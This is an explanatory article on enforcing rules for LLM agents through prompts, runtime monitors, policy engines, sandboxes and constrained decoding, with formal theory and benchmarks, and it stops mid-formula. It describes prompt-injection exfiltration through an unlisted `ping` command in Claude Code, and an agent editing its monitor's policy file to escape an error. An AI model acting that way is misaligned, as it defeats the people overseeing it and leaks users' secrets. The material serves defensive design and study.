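# Formal runtime enforcement and natural-language rules for constraining LLM agents

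## How an agent acts and where a rule can be applied

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop with ordinary software, which carries out the actions the model proposes, such as looking up an order, sending an email, or running a command on a computer. Because those actions have effects outside the conversation, the people who deploy agents want them to follow rules, and there are two broad ways to do this. With a prompt-stated rule, they write the rule in ordinary language in the text the model reads and rely on the model to follow it. With runtime enforcement, a program outside the model checks each action while the agent runs, and blocks or changes any action that breaks the rule. Security engineers have used runtime enforcement for decades, and an operating system does much the same to every program it runs.

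### The agent loop

The loop begins with a prompt, which is longer and more structured than the line a user types. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the prompt is a list of items, each with a role that indicates how much weight its content should carry. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user, and assistant. A company that runs an agent normally puts its rules near the top, in what developers call the system prompt.

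The model generates output from this list one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The output is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. After a tool call, the software around the model runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message. Bolin notes that a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. The trace is the whole record of messages, calls and results in one run.

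According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." It emits a request that other code executes. Checks on tool calls are possible because a program can run between the request and its execution.

Here is a tool call that would take back a water bottle and refund a credit card. The function and its arguments are the ones that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, use for their simulated shop, and the layout follows Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*:

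```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "return_delivered_order_items",
  "input": {
    "order_id": "#W2890441",
    "item_ids": ["2366567022"],
    "payment_method_id": "credit_card_1061405"
  }
}
```

The software finds the function by its name, passes it the `input`, and sends back a result with the same `id`. If the function fails, the result has an error flag and a text explaining the error. A program that blocks a call can send a message in the same kind of result, such as "refunds go to the original payment method or a gift card on the account". The model reads that text on the next pass and can propose a different call, so blocking an action doesn't have to end the run.

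### A refund agent with five rules

Suppose a shop deploys an agent to handle refunds and wants it to keep five rules:

- R1: confirm the customer's identity before opening an order.
- R2: refund only to the original payment method or a gift card already on the account.
- R3: send customer data to no outside address.
- R4: do not end the session while a promised refund is unpaid.
- R5: do not pressure the customer.

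R1 and R2 appear almost word for word in the retail policy that *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives its test agent. That policy requires the agent to locate the customer's account by email, or by name and zip code, even when the customer has already given a user id. The other three rules are invented but ordinary.

The five rules are worded similarly but constrain different things. R1 constrains the order of two steps, and R2 constrains one argument of one call. R3 limits where information can end up, whatever route it takes. R4 requires that something eventually happen, and R5 governs tone.

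### Five places to apply a rule

The easiest place to apply a rule is the prompt. The model reads the rule alongside everything else in its input, including the conversation so far, the results of tool calls, and any document a tool has fetched. But nothing checks whether the agent follows the rule, and the same input may include a prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has planted in material the agent reads. Barres and colleagues' agent prompt is a simple example of this method. It contains the policy and the line "Try to be helpful and always follow the policy." Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Developers can try to impose any rule this way, which Baracaldo considers both the method's appeal and its problem.

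A rule can also be applied during token sampling, while the model is generating text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In constrained decoding, software excludes the tokens that would break a grammar before picking the next one. Because the software works from the grammar and the text generated so far, it can ensure that a refund call has a `payment_method_id` in the right format. With an ordinary grammar, it cannot check whether the customer paid with that card, because that information is in a database.

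Each proposed action then goes to the monitor, a program outside the model that allows or blocks it. A monitor that keeps the trace can base this decision on what came before the action. R1 requires this because a call that opens an order looks the same whether or not the customer has confirmed their identity. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that also tracks an action's provenance, meaning the earlier messages, tool results and approvals that influenced it.

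A policy engine checks tool calls one at a time against written authorization rules. It receives the function's name, the arguments, the caller's identity and any other facts a developer supplies. It is well suited to enforcing R2, provided it can look up how the customer paid. *guardscope* (2026) names Rego, Cedar and CEL among the languages engineers use to write such policies, and lists Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which makes a policy decision on every tool call. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an engine at a network gateway may lack information about the agent's current task and about whether untrusted text influenced the call. Policy engines and trace monitors overlap, since an engine that receives the history as an input is effectively a trace monitor.

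Below all of these is the operating system, which can put the agent's process in a sandbox, a set of limits on the files, programs and network addresses it can reach. The operating system can detect concrete operations, such as opening a file or a connection, however the agent arrived at them. *ActPlane* (2026) gives the example of a git commit (a command that records changes to code) inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. A check on tool calls receives only the request to run the script, while the operating system can detect the commit itself. But the operating system cannot identify a higher-level action such as a refund, and a sandbox covers only the processes inside it. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the built-in shell tool, and that tools from outside servers have to supply their own safeguards.

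The division into five places is a convenience, and other papers divide the stack differently. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds at least six places and recommends using several at once. A check in any of these places can only stop requests that pass through it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) applies the old security principle of complete mediation, which requires every request to pass through the monitor. The paper also cautions that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what its author intended. This applies to all five rules of the refund agent.

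### Deterministic checks and model judges

Security engineers separate the point that intercepts an action from the point that decides what to do about it, and Baracaldo applies this division to agents. Either ordinary code or another language model can make the decision, and that choice matters at least as much as where the action is intercepted.

A deterministic check gives the same verdict on the same input and calls no language model. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) builds such checks as small Python predicates over a call's arguments and the state of the database. One for R2 could be as short as this:

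```python
def r2_allows(call, order, account):
    target = call["payment_method_id"]
    return target == order["paid_with"] or target in account["gift_cards"]
```

A function can return the same verdict every time and still be wrong. R2 requires a gift card *already* on the account, but this function approves one that a thief added five minutes ago.

Nobody knows how to write a function like that for R5. A list of banned phrases would catch "last chance" but miss an agent that politely asks for the fourth time whether the customer would prefer store credit. A developer who wants to check R5 at run time will probably use a model judge, a second language model that receives the rule and the proposed message and returns a verdict. *StepGuard* (2026) applies a similar check to actions by running a guard model before each tool executes.

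Although the judge sits outside the agent, it is better understood as another natural-language rule, read by a second model, than as the same sort of enforcement as the Python function. That model can misread the rule or give different verdicts on the same message, and planted text can reach it too. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, score their benchmark with code because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack a model that evaluates it.

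Baracaldo calls the two kinds hard and soft enforcement, and recommends hard enforcement whenever the rule is concrete enough to allow it. For a vague target such as sycophancy, soft enforcement is currently the best option. Some designs combine the two. In Conseca, a system in Baracaldo's survey, a language model writes a policy to fit the context, which is a nondeterministic step, and ordinary code then enforces the policy deterministically.

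### What it means for a rule to hold up

A violation is an action that breaks a rule and takes effect. An attempt that a monitor blocks in time does not count, a convention that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states explicitly. A monitor that blocked everything would score best on this measure alone, so a fair test also has to count over-blocking, which means stopping an action that the rule's author would have allowed. For example, a crude version of R3 would stop the agent from emailing customers their own receipts, because a customer's address is outside the shop. Safe success covers both concerns by requiring that a run finish the task and break no rule.

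Then there is consistency, since the same model can handle the same request well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at the same task. If an agent tries a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

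The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* trials in which every trial succeeded, and the expectation averages it over tasks. If an agent handles one refund request correctly in 6 of 8 trials, its pass^1 is 0.75, its pass^2 is 15/28 or about 0.54, and its pass^4 is 15/70 or about 0.21. The older measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, would be 1 at *k* = 4, because only two of the eight trials failed. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test four solutions and keep the one that works, but pass^k is better suited to a shop that can't discard the wrong refunds its agent issues.

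### The benchmarks: τ-bench, τ²-bench and AgentDojo

Researchers at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released the benchmark τ-bench in 2024, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent gets a written policy and tools that read and change a mock database, while another language model plays the customer from a script the agent cannot read. At the end, code compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent told the customer the required facts. The tools enforce some of the rules, so even an agent given its rules only in the prompt is under partial enforcement. For example, the tools return an error if a payment ID is missing from the customer's profile, but the airline's baggage allowances appear only in the policy text.

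τ-bench's scoring also misses some policy violations, so a pass rate can easily overstate how often an agent succeeds safely. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could violate the policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass. Skipping the identity check in R1 would also go undetected, since looking up a customer doesn't change the database.

In τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues kept the retail and airline domains and added a third, telecom, in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as toggling airplane mode, and the agent has to talk them through a repair. The 114 telecom tasks are a sample from 2,285 that a program generated. The team also reviewed conversations by hand and found that the simulated customers made errors in 40% of retail conversations, 47% of airline ones and 16% of telecom ones. Errors that made the task impossible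 occurred in 12%, 13% and 6% of conversations, respectively.

Princeton HAL reports on its *τ-bench (airline, original)* page that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictions with the policy. In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* made broad corrections to the older tasks and added banking and voice tests. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) still found about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid in *J-tau*, a Japanese adaptation. They also found that the standard scoring discards runs in which a model persistently returns nothing, which raised one small model's airline score from 28.7 to 93.3. The strongest 2026 models fail fewer than one task in five, so a 10% fault rate is large relative to their remaining failures. Because the airline set has only 50 tasks, a two-point gap between two agents is a difference of one task.

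AgentDojo tests how an agent behaves when the material it reads contains an attack, which makes it the closest of the three to R3. Debenedetti and colleagues built four mock environments (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank) with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, such as mailing out a security code or wiring money to the attacker. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. The paper reports the attack success rate, benign utility (the share of tasks the agent solves with no attack present) and utility under attack (the share of cases in which the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects).

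That last measure is nearly safe success, but papers use it differently. *SecOPD* (2026) describes it as user-task success under injection and notes that the measures can overlap, so a run that pays the user's bill and also wires money to the attacker could count towards both. The same paper uses a later version of AgentDojo with 949 cases. The added cases are all in the office workspace, so overall rates from the two versions are not directly comparable.

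*AgentDyn* (2026) criticizes AgentDojo and similar benchmarks for static tasks, overly simple requests and the absence of helpful instructions in third-party text. Without such instructions, a defence that over-blocks by ignoring every instruction in a tool result would lose little on the benchmark, but it would fail when a user asks the agent to follow the steps in a colleague's email.

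## What theory says a monitor can and cannot enforce

Researchers developed most of the theory of monitors before LLM agents existed, to work out which rules an operating system or a firewall could enforce on an untrusted program. They modelled the program only as a source of actions. This model fits an LLM agent well because the proofs don't depend on why the program takes an action. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) attempts to revise the earlier limits on enforcement for agents that use tools.

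### Safety and liveness

Take a run to be a sequence of steps, possibly endless, and a property to be the set of runs that a rule accepts. Informally, a safety property means that nothing bad happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned these slogans into definitions. *P* is a safety property if every run σ outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation β can repair:

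$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\, \forall \beta:\; \sigma_{[..i]}\,\beta \notin P$$

Here σ<sub>[..i]</sub> is the first *i* steps of the run. A refund to a stranger's card is a bad thing in this sense, because it happens at an identifiable step and nothing the agent does later takes it back. *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning α can still turn out well:

$$\forall \alpha\;\, \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

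"Every promised refund eventually gets paid" is a liveness property. The agent could still pay an outstanding refund on the next step, however long it has waited, so no unfinished trace proves that it broke the rule.

Many rules combine safety and liveness. "Pay every promised refund, and only to the original card" has a safety part (no payments to other cards) and a liveness part (promised refunds are eventually paid). Alpern and Schneider used topology to prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, but the argument can also be given directly. Given a property *P*, let *S* be the safety property containing every run whose finite beginnings can each be extended to a run in *P*. Let *L* contain all runs that are in *P* or outside *S*. Since *S* contains *P*, the runs in both *S* and *L* are exactly those in *P*. *L* is a liveness property because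 every finite beginning can be extended to a run in *L*. If a beginning can't be extended to a run in *P*, all its continuations are outside *S* and therefore in *L*.

### A monitor that can only stop the run

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers a monitor that watches a program's steps and can only halt the program before a forbidden one. Because of these limits, such a monitor can enforce safety properties at most.

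A monitor can observe only the current run, not the other runs the program might have produced. Any rule it enforces must therefore be a test, *P̂*, that each run passes or fails by itself.

It has no access to the future either. Suppose a finite trace τ fails the test, but some longer trace that begins with τ would pass. The program might stop right after τ, so the monitor must prohibit τ, and in doing so it also prohibits the acceptable longer run. The monitor can enforce the rule exactly only if no continuation σ ever redeems a bad beginning:

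$$\neg \hat{P}(\tau) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall \sigma:\; \neg \hat{P}(\tau\sigma)$$

Finally, a monitor that rejects a run has to do so after finitely many steps, which means that every bad run needs a finite beginning that is already bad:

$$\neg \hat{P}(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i:\; \neg \hat{P}(\sigma_{[..i]})$$

Put these requirements together and the result is a safety property. The converse fails, though. "Never keep a customer waiting more than sixty seconds" is a safety property, but halting the agent doesn't halt the clock. Schneider points out that the same kind of rule becomes enforceable if it counts execution steps instead of seconds, since a halted program takes no more steps. (It would be a hollow victory for the customer.)

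Schneider describes these monitors as security automata. An automaton has states and transitions between them, each triggered by actions that pass a test. If no transition from the current state fits the proposed action, the monitor blocks it. Schneider's example forbids sending messages after reading a file. R1 is similar, but it forbids opening an order until the agent has confirmed the customer's identity. The automaton for R1 starts in a state called *unconfirmed*, and a successful identity check moves it to *confirmed*. Opening an order has no transition from *unconfirmed*, so the monitor blocks it. Every other action leaves the automaton in *unconfirmed*. In *confirmed*, the monitor allows every action.

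Two states are enough only if each session has one customer. Otherwise the agent could confirm Alice's identity and then open Bob's order. Schneider's notation allows the state to be a variable, which fixes this:

```
state: confirmed = {}        # customers who have passed the identity check

identity_check_passed(c)                     ->  add c to confirmed
open_order(o), where owner(o) in confirmed   ->  no change
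any action other than open_order             ->  no change
```

An action that matches none of the three lines is a violation. R1 is a history-based access rule, a kind that Basin (2012) gives as an example of what Schneider's monitors can enforce.

Schneider found that letting a monitor notify the program instead of halting it doesn't change which rules can be enforced. This case covers most agent monitors, which usually return an error message and let the agent try something else. Monitors for safety properties can also be combined, so a shop can enforce both R1 and R2 by using a separate program for each. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but it blocks runs that the original allows, and in the extreme case it blocks every run.

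### Monitors that insert and suppress actions

R4 tells the agent not to end the session while a promised refund is unpaid. Read literally, this is a safety property, because ending the session with the refund outstanding is a bad step. The monitor can block that step if the agent has to call `end_session` to finish. But the shop presumably wants the customer to get the money. An automaton in Schneider's paper has nearly the same problem. It forbids a seller who has taken a customer's payment from doing anything except serving that customer, so the seller can comply by doing nothing. A refund agent could likewise comply by keeping the session open without ever paying the refund.

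In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied more powerful monitors called edit automata, which can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions it did not attempt. The paper requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that the actions that reach the outside world obey the rule, and transparent, meaning that the monitor does not change a run that already obeys the rule.

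Edit automata can enforce every safety property that a halting monitor can, and some rules that are not safety properties. Much as in a database transaction, the monitor holds back a series of actions while reporting to the program that they succeeded, and releases them once the series as a whole satisfies the rule. For R4, it could hold back the message "I've refunded your $40" until the agent makes the refund call, then release both. If the agent never makes the call, the customer never receives the message, so the rule holds even though the customer gets no refund.

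A monitor can't always hold an action back while it decides whether to allow it. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it, because no reply comes until the email is sent. It also can't hold back a promise in a live chat when the agent's next step depends on the customer's answer. Inserting an action can fail too, because the monitor may lack the secret keys the action requires. To pay the refund itself, for example, a monitor would need payment credentials and the correct amount.

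The rules that Ligatti and colleagues prove enforceable in this way are the renewal properties. A rule is a renewal property if an infinite run obeys it exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite beginnings do. This excludes some sensible rules, such as the rule that an agent must eventually pay every refund it promises. Suppose an agent always promises a new refund just before paying the previous one. It eventually pays each refund, but after the first promise at least one is always owed, so a monitor that holds the agent's actions until nothing is owed would never release them.

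Real sessions end, which removes this difficulty. If every run is finite, every property is a renewal property, and edit automata can enforce any rule that a program can evaluate on a finite trace and that a run with no actions satisfies. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and evaluates it with a version of temporal logic made for finite traces. On this view, R4 becomes a check at the end of the session that no promise is still unpaid. If one is, a monitor that can only block will refuse to let the agent stop, which doesn't make the payment, while a monitor that can insert the payment could make it. Neither monitor can do much if the session ends because the server crashed.

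### Why information flow compares runs

R3 forbids sending customer data to any outside address. Suppose the agent reads a customer's order history and then fetches one of two pages from a supplier's website, page A if the customer has ever bought a medical device and page B if not. Neither request contains customer data, but a supplier who knows the pattern learns from either one whether the customer has ever bought a medical device.

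In one trace, the agent reads the history and fetches page A. This is harmless if the agent would have fetched page A for any customer, but it is a leak if the agent would have fetched page B for a different customer. No test on the trace can separate the two cases, because they differ only in what the agent would have done in a run that didn't happen.

The classical formulation of this idea is noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, express Goguen and Meseguer's original definition as a condition on the set *T* of all runs of a deterministic system. For every run *t* there must be another run *t′* that has no secret inputs and looks the same to an outsider:

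$$\forall t \in T\;\, \exists t' \in T:\;\; \text{secret inputs}(t') = \varepsilon \;\wedge\; \text{public events}(t') = \text{public events}(t)$$

They call a condition on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Secrecy is one example. Another is "the mean response time over all runs is below one second", because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

An agent that samples its output is not deterministic, so the definition has to be loosened. The generalized version requires that, for any two runs, the system also has a possible third run, however unlikely, that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. An agent that fetched page A for 99% of medical customers and 1% of everyone else would pass, even though the supplier could guess very well which customers were medical. Even the formal definition can therefore be weaker than what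 R3 was meant to require.

A monitor that watches one run at a time cannot enforce noninterference exactly. Rerunning the agent without the customer's data would provide some of the information the monitor lacks, but a mechanism that did this would fall outside Schneider's definition of a monitor. Schneider left open how much such mechanisms could enforce.

In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule that implies the one they can't check. The crudest such rule, adapted from Schneider's automaton, forbids sending anything outside after reading customer data. It is sound, but it also blocks sending a customer their own receipt. Taint tracking is more precise because it labels sensitive data and blocks only the messages that labelled data has reached (the later section on policy engines explains how this works in an agent). *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) reports that taint tracking covers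 explicit copying of labelled data, with some false positives, but misses leaks through the agent's choices, such as whether it opens page A or page B. A monitor can track those choices too, but then it rejects nearly every disclosure made after the agent has read something it wasn't authorized to use, including compliant disclosures.

Language models make this trade-off worse, because anything in the input may affect anything in the output. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* records each model message as depending on every message in the history the model received. Once the agent reads a customer record, everything it writes with that record in its history counts as influenced by the record. The monitor is designed to record too many dependencies rather than too few, because an unnecessary one can only cause extra blocking, while a missing one could let a leak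 through.

### The conditions behind every guarantee

All of these theorems assume complete mediation, meaning that every relevant action passes through the monitor, which is hard to arrange. Schneider's automaton forbids sending after reading only if its `Send` test covers every way of sending, and a program may have many, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target." *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack that used one such gap in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many of the shell commands that can send data out, but not before running `ping`, which whoever wrote the list had not recognized as a sending command. Because `ping` looks up the name of the machine it contacts, an attacker who controlled that domain could have the agent write stolen keys into the name.

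The agent must also be unable to tamper with the monitor. An agent with a shell and write access to the monitor's policy file can give itself permission to do anything, and it may do so just to get rid of an error.

The other condition is that the facts the monitor reads are true. The R1 automaton blocks exactly the right calls if `identity_check_passed` means that the actual customer passed. If the check asks only for a name and a zip code, a thief who has read both off an old envelope passes too, and the monitor allows the thief's calls even though it enforces R1 correctly. A fact's trustworthiness depends heavily on its source. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, the retail rules take an order's original payment method from the shop's system state, while some airline rules depend on the customer's stated reason for cancelling, which software has to extract from the conversation.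 The paper's guarantee is conditional on both complete mediation and what it calls faithful observation.

Formal proofs about the policy don't remove these conditions. *Tether* (2026) uses a language model to write proofs that no sequence of permitted actions leads to a state its designers have defined as bad, and the proof checker Lean verifies them. This is valuable for its benchmark policy, which has 24 rules plus various allowlists and exemptions, too many for a person to check reliably by eye. But the proofs cover only the rules, so they don't apply to an action that never reaches the policy engine.

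### Where the five rules fall

| Rule | Kind of property | What a monitor can do | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: identity before orders | Safety, depends on history | Enforce it exactly | A weak identity check |
| R2: refund to original method or existing gift card | Safety, depends on one call and stored facts | Enforce it exactly | No record of when a gift card was added |
| R3: no customer data to outside addresses | Information flow, compares runs | Enforce a stricter rule | Over-blocking, or missed indirect leaks |
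| R4: no unpaid promises at the end | Safety as worded, liveness as intended | Refuse to end, or pay if it has the means | Stalling, crashes, timeouts |
| R5: no pressure | Safety | Enforce whatever test for pressure it has | The test |

R5 belongs in the safety rows because its logical form is "never send a message that pressures the customer". This is about as simple as a safety property can be, and its automaton has one state. Temporal logic can express R5, but there is no computable test for the word "pressures", and a more expressive logic wouldn't provide one.

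Schneider's definition requires every test in an automaton to be computable. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that an exact monitor, one that stops every forbidden trace and no permitted one, exists if and only if the set of forbidden traces is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can correctly determine whether any given trace is forbidden.

They then compare two kinds of violation. The first is an action from a fixed list, such as deleting a file. An exact monitor for this kind is trivial if it receives every action and can stop it. By a version of Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always determine from an arbitrary program's text whether the program will ever delete a file, but a monitor can stop the deletion when the program attempts it. This is a good argument for checking what an agent's script does as it runs rather than inspecting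 its text beforehand.

In the other kind, the agent commits the violation by delivering a text from a forbidden set. Waiting doesn't help, because the monitor must classify the text before releasing it. If the set is undecidable, no monitor can classify every text correctly.

R5 is of this kind, but nobody has proved it undecidable. Amer and colleagues prove undecidability for messages that lead a recipient to a harmful action, but their recipient is an idealized one who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. "It is not a theorem about persuasion," they write. Chat messages also have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many possible messages, and every finite set is decidable. In principle, a monitor could look up each message in a very large table, but nobody can fill in the table because nobody has said precisely which messages count as pressure.

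The shop could define pressure more precisely, for example by ruling that a second offer of store credit after a refusal is pressure. R5 would then be as enforceable as R1, but it would differ somewhat from what the shop meant. The shop could also use a model judge. The monitor would then enforce, quite reliably, the rule "send no message that the judge flags", but experiments would be needed to measure how closely that rule matches R5. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorems set no minimum on a guard's average error, so a judge could be right nearly all the time.

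### The NIST theorem on guardrails

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist, had published the proof that May in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, under the title *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026). The theorem in Vassilev's 2025 manuscript is narrower than the announcement.

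A checker is a program that accepts a true statement if it comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The main theorem assumes prompts of unlimited length and unlimited computing power. Under these assumptions, for every checker there is a true statement, related to the prompts that a policy forbids, that the checker can never verify. A companion theorem extends the claim to systems with a finite context window and far fewer rules than possible prompts.

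The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Let *x* be a forbidden prompt, and consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts and only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many *x*. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a verified case, and output that *x*. The search program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits. This contradicts the verified statement that every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits.

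So the statement that the checker can't verify is about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a guard can block the prompt without settling it. The proof draws *x* from the set of prompts that, by definition, the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". A guard that rejected every prompt would satisfy the theorem and let no attack through. The proof therefore does not establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

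The conclusion may still be true in practice. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which most single attacks on agents failed, but attackers who kept trying eventually broke nearly every agent. That result better supports NIST's advice to keep searching for new attacks, keep updating the guardrails and limit the damage when an attack gets through. R2 limits damage in this way. A prompt that completely takes over the refund agent can make it request a refund to the attacker's card, but the request is still checked against the payment method on file, and the prompt's wording has no effect on that check.

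## Grammar-constrained decoding: what it guarantees and what it distorts

A monitor allows or blocks an action after the model has proposed it. Constrained decoding works earlier, while the model is writing the proposal, and makes some proposals impossible to write. Its main use is to ensure that tool calls are valid JSON, the text format of the refund call in the first section.

### Masking one token at a time

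Software picks each token according to the model's probabilities, and without a constraint it can pick any token. Even a model that writes well-formed calls 99% of the time produces, on average, one malformed call in every hundred.

To prevent this, a developer supplies a grammar, a set of rules that describes every allowed output. For tool calls the grammar usually comes from a JSON schema, which lists the fields of a call and what each may contain. The decoding software then does four things at every step:

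1. It updates its record of where the text so far stands in the grammar.
2. It finds every token that could come next in some complete, valid output.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. Engineers call this masking.
4. It renormalizes, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose the shop refunds to credit cards and gift cards but not to PayPal. Its schema could require `payment_method_id` to match this pattern, where `[0-9]+` means one or more digits:

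```
(credit_card|gift_card)_[0-9]+
```

The agent has written the call as far as the opening quotation mark of that field, and the model's probabilities for the next token are these (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `paypal` | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| `credit` | 0.30 | yes | 0.67 |
| `gift` | 0.15 | yes | 0.33 |
| everything else | 0.05 | no | 0 |

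If the software picks `credit`, the pattern allows only `_card_` next, whatever probability the model gives it. The pattern then requires a digit, after which it allows more digits or the closing quotation mark.

Unlike a monitor, a mask can't return an error message. Here the model favoured PayPal, perhaps because the customer had asked for it, but the mask made it write a card number instead, and nothing in its input explained the change.

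### Grammars, tokens and speed

The payment pattern is a regular expression, so a finite automaton can check it. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, like the two-state monitor for R1. JSON as a whole needs more, because objects can be nested to any depth and a fixed number of states can't keep count of the open brackets. A context-free grammar can describe this nesting. To follow such a grammar, the software uses a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack. It puts an item on the stack when a bracket opens and removes it when the bracket closes.

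Even context-free grammars cannot express some constraints, such as the rule that a program may only use variables it has declared. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) handles this rule for a variant of the programming language Lua by rebuilding parts of the grammar as the program grows, using the variables and types declared so far.

Grammars and models also divide text differently. A grammar's basic symbols are units such as numbers, names and brackets, while a model's tokens are whatever fragments were common in its training text. In an example from Li, Rahili and Zhao, `({` is a single token, but its two characters belong to different segments of the grammar. Their remedy, token healing, removes the token that crosses the boundary and requires the next token to begin with the part of the removed token that fits the current segment.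 A token can also cover only part of a symbol, so the software has to track progress within symbols as well as between them.

Testing every token against the grammar at every step would be slow, since vocabularies can exceed 100,000 tokens. Engines such as Outlines and XGrammar do much of this work in advance. XGrammar also runs its grammar computations on the CPU while the GPU runs the model. Advance work is less worthwhile when the grammar keeps changing, so Li, Rahili and Zhao sample a token first, check it, and look for another only if it fails. On their task, this was more than three times as fast as compiling each new pattern. Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, check only the model's top-scoring tokens, which made decoding up to 8.5 times faster than with a standard search tree. Their lists of permitted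 outputs had up to 5.9 million entries.

How a developer writes the grammar also affects speed. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that two grammars for the same language always produce the same masks. But for an engine that records every possible parse, the work per token can stay constant with one grammar and grow with the square of the text's length with the other.

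### What a finished output guarantees

As Alpay and Senturk state it, the guarantee is that every output that reaches the end-of-output token belongs to the grammar's language. This holds because the mask allows a token only if some valid output begins with the resulting text, and allows the end token only when the text is already a valid output. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model or on what it has read, so even a prompt injection that completely takes over the refund agent can't make it write a PayPal account into that field.

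The guarantee covers only finished outputs. If the model reaches its token limit in the middle of a call, the output is a fragment such as `"credit_card_10`. The pattern `[0-9]+` also sets no maximum length, so a model could keep adding digits forever without breaking the grammar. Li, Rahili and Zhao discuss this problem for integers in code and solve it by including in the pattern the symbol that ends the number. The shop could instead require exactly seven digits. The guarantee also requires the engine to reject tokens that lead to dead ends. An engine that rejects only immediate errors can reach a point where no valid token is left.

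A finished call can be valid but wrong, which *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls "wrong answer, valid schema". *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested how often this happens by asking 21 models to extract information into JSON. Every model produced passable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. The benchmark also compared three models with and without the provider's schema enforcement on 115 audio-based examples. Enforcement changed value accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points, but GPT-5.4's rate of passable JSON fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. Truncated outputs or incomplete support for the schema could explain this drop, which is a good reason to validate calls after generation even when the provider promises valid JSON.

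For R2, the rule on where refunds may go, the pattern excludes PayPal but accepts `credit_card_1061405` whether or not the card belongs to the customer. A developer could generate a new schema for each order that lists only the payment IDs R2 permits, a far shorter list than the ones Ye and colleagues used. But the program that looks up the order and builds the list would then determine which destinations are allowed, and it would need the same facts as the Python check in the first section. The mask also constrains only calls that pass through this decoder. R1 would need masks that change with the history of the run, which the next section covers under temporal logic.

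### How masking changes the model's choices

Masking has a side effect that is easy to miss. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the complete output *x*, and let *L* be the set of valid outputs. The natural way to impose the grammar is to discard the invalid outputs and scale up all the others by the same factor:

$$p(x \mid L) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{x' \in L} p(x')} \qquad \text{for } x \in L$$

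Masking does something else. It renormalizes at every step, over the set *V<sub>i</sub>* of tokens allowed at step *i*:

$$q(x) = \prod_i \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\sum_{t \in V_i} p(t \mid x_{<i})} \qquad \text{for } x \in L$$

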